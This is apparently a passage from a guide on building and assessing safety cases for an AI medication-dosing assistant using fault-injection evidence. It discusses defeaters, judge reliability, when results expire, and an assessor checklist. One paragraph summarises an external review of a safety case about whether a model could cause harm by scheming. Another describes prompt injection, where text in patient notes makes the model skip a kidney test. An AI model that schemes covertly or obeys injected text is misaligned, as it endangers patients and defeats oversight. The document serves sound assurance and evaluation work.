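A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence doesn't justify the claim. A ward log in which the assistant missed 12 of 60 wrong sheets would be a rebutting defeater for the 90% claim. If the pharmacists had scored the runs from an outdated dose table, that would be an undercutting defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) instead calls unreliable evidence "undermining" and uses "undercutting" only for flaws in the reasoning.

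To judge whether evidence is worth anything, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c the claim. Suppose the assistant handles 20 injections out of 20. If its true coverage is 95%, the chance of this result is about 36%, and if it is 80%, the chance is about 1%. The weight for 95% against 80% is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. Now suppose that all 20 injections led to doses a thousand times too high. Any working checker would catch those whatever its coverage of realistic faults, so both chances are near 100% and the weight is near zero. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to exact numbers here, but the question is useful either way.

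Five defeaters are particularly relevant to injection results.

**The faults were unrealistic.** *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares injection methods for cloud software, lists five factors that affect a fault's realism: the change, its location, the conditions that activate it, its context and the failure that follows. An assessor can compare injected faults with logged ones on each factor. For the assistant, the context includes the question that led to each wrong sheet.

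**Some faults never took effect.** This need not be a serious problem, since 1,189 of 1,191 faults took effect in He and colleagues' experiments, a far higher share than in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The developer can answer this defeater by showing the text that the model received in each run.

**The developer may have tuned the mechanism to the list of faults.** The assessor should ask when each fault was added to the list and when the developer last changed the checker, the prompt or the model. Faults added after the last change give a fairer test, as do faults kept secret from the developer.

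**The testers discarded runs.** Suppose they dropped 40 wrong-document runs because of "technical problems". If all 40 were misses, coverage would be 470/540, or 87.0%, which is below the claimed 90%. In the Samsung and Siemens chip campaign, excluding faults that never took effect had a similarly large influence on the result. Some exclusions are reasonable but narrow the claim. He et al. injected faults only into tasks that an agent had already solved without faults, so their results apply only to tasks within the agent's ability.

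**The oracle was unreliable.** He et al. compared automated judges with human reviewers. One language-model judge wrongly reported that the agent had relied on false information in 5 of 32 fault-free runs. It made the same mistake in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had received false information but had not relied on it. Testing a judge only on fault-free runs can therefore make it look much better than it is. AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, made the more dangerous mistake of missing failures when they adapted it to the task. It recognised at least 90% of failures when the log contained evidence against the false information, but only 9% when it didn't. A judge like that would miss many of the assistant's silent failures and make the assistant's coverage look too high.

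The people who wrote the argument are badly placed to find its defeaters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest three rounds of criticism, by the team, by colleagues outside the team and by outsiders. In one outside review, six reviewers spent about four person-months in total on a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). The argument assumed that this would take the stealth of a highly skilled human. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives counterexamples, including the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth.

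A developer can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, changing the product, narrowing the claim or accepting the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some doubts to remain if the developer has examined and openly accepted them. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues drew on 46 publications to derive 16 criteria for recording such decisions. A card for the assistant might contain the following.

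| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Challenge | One pharmacy database supplies both the information sheets and the checker's table, so a wrong entry could get past the checker |
| Source | An outside reviewer, during the design review of version 3.2 |
| Scope | Every drug in the database |
| Severity | High, because the nurse would see no warning |
| Response | A second pharmacist checks each new entry, and testers inject wrong entries into the database itself |
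| Remaining doubt | Both pharmacists may rely on the same faulty reference book |
| Reopen when | The hospital changes its database supplier, or an incident involves a wrong entry |

The last entry matters because an answer that was adequate for one version may be wrong for the next.

### When results expire

An injection result describes the version of the system that the testers had, and even a small change can make the result obsolete. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, removing a cue to reread the booking cut the number of runs in which the agent did so from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number in which it relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. By contrast, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reports that adding a prompt line asking the agent to check every result made no measurable difference. Agents noticed 60.6% of silent faults without the line and 59.6% with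 it. The developer therefore can't tell from a change's size or purpose whether old results still hold.

| Change | Results in doubt | What to rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | All those in which the model drafts or reviews a dose | Every fault class, and the fault-free runs |
| New prompt | The same | A sample from every class, then the full class wherever results differ |
| New laboratory service | Timeouts and wrong laboratory values | Those faults, with the new service's actual error messages |
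| New document store | Wrong documents | A new search for the retriever's mistakes, then that class |
| New dose table | All warnings from the checker | The checker alone, on stored drafts from earlier runs |
| New ward | None for the old wards, but coverage on the new one is unknown | Every class, with questions from the new ward |

Rerunning the checker on stored drafts takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. This works only if the stored drafts are still typical of what the model produces, so it can't be used after the model is replaced.

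To choose what to rerun, the developer needs a record of which components each test used and which claims rely on that test. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (Zeller, 2021) outlines a way to automate this for industrial software. Engineers keep the design, the safety analysis and the safety case as linked models. When the design changes, software updates the analysis, generates new fault-injection tests from it and identifies the affected parts of the argument. The paper does not test a complete system, and the method relies on models of how each component fails, which nobody has in comparable detail for a language model.

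Records of this kind can miss unexpected connections, so the developer should also test a small sample from the classes that seem unaffected. After a change of document store, she might rerun 60 faults from the corrupted-output class, which had 98% coverage before the change, and repeat the full campaign if four or more get through. If coverage hasn't changed, she would repeat the campaign unnecessarily about 3% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 88%, she would repeat it about 94% of the time, but if it has fallen only to 95%, she would do so only about a third of the time.

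Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that a provider may update a model without telling the businesses that use it. These businesses can ask for a fixed version and inject a small set of faults every day to detect changes. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence about AI systems often loses its value suddenly, and that some agent systems may need recertification within weeks. A safety case should therefore list the events that would end its validity, with an expiry date as a backstop. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found no such list in it, although the company was developing some of the abilities it had argued the model lacked.

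### What other methods contribute

Fault injection is one of several sources of evidence, and each has a different blind spot.

| Method | What it supplies that injection cannot | What injection adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary testing | How often the product is wrong when nothing has broken, and how often it gives false alarms | Frequent use of protections that would otherwise seldom act |
| Red-teaming, in which people try to make the product misbehave | New kinds of failure, and attacks that adapt to the defences | Repeatable measurements of a known weakness |
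| Field monitoring | Real fault rates, the real mix of questions and the way nurses react | Results before any patient is at risk, and knowledge of exactly what went wrong |

Knowing exactly what went wrong matters most for silent failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly. Monitoring that counts error messages would also miss the wrong values. A tester who injected the wrong value knows it is there and can see whether anything reacted to it.

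The methods work best in sequence. Suppose a red team discovers that the model treats a sentence in a patient's notes as an instruction and skips the kidney test. The developer might never have thought of this fault herself. She adds it to her list and injects it into 200 records to measure how often the assistant gives a wrong dose. She then searches the ward's records for similar sentences to estimate how often the fault occurs in practice. She also needs the injections to check whether her repair works.

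### A checklist for assessors

A complete safety case is of little use if the person who approves the product doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues think this risk is growing as deadlines shorten and AI systems write more of the documents. They propose asking decision-makers to show they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them. A hospital's safety officer could start by predicting what would happen to the 94% if the assistant were moved to a children's ward.

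An assessor can use the following questions to check a claim that relies on fault injection.

1. Which of the six claims is the developer making, and what decision depends on it?
2. What exactly did the testers alter, where, when and for how long?
3. Which product did they test, including the model, prompt, tools, data sources and settings, and is it the one in use?
4. Where did the faults come from, and how do they compare with faults in the product's own records?
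5. Which known faults did the testers leave out, and why?
6. Where did the questions come from, and how many different ones were there?
7. What shows that each fault took effect, and which component responded to it?
8. How many runs did the testers start, how many did they discard, and what would the result be if every discarded run were a miss?
9. Who or what judged the responses, and how often was that judge wrong in each fault class?
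10. What happened in the fault-free runs, including false alarms and differences between repeats?
11. Which runs support the stated percentage, and does the confidence bound allow for repeated questions?
12. Did the developer change the product after seeing these faults, and how did it handle new ones?
13. If the claim is about risk, where do the fault rates come from, and how much of the total is an assumption?
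14. Who outside the team looked for defeaters, and which doubts did the developer accept?
15. Which changes or events end the claim's validity, and who is watching for them?
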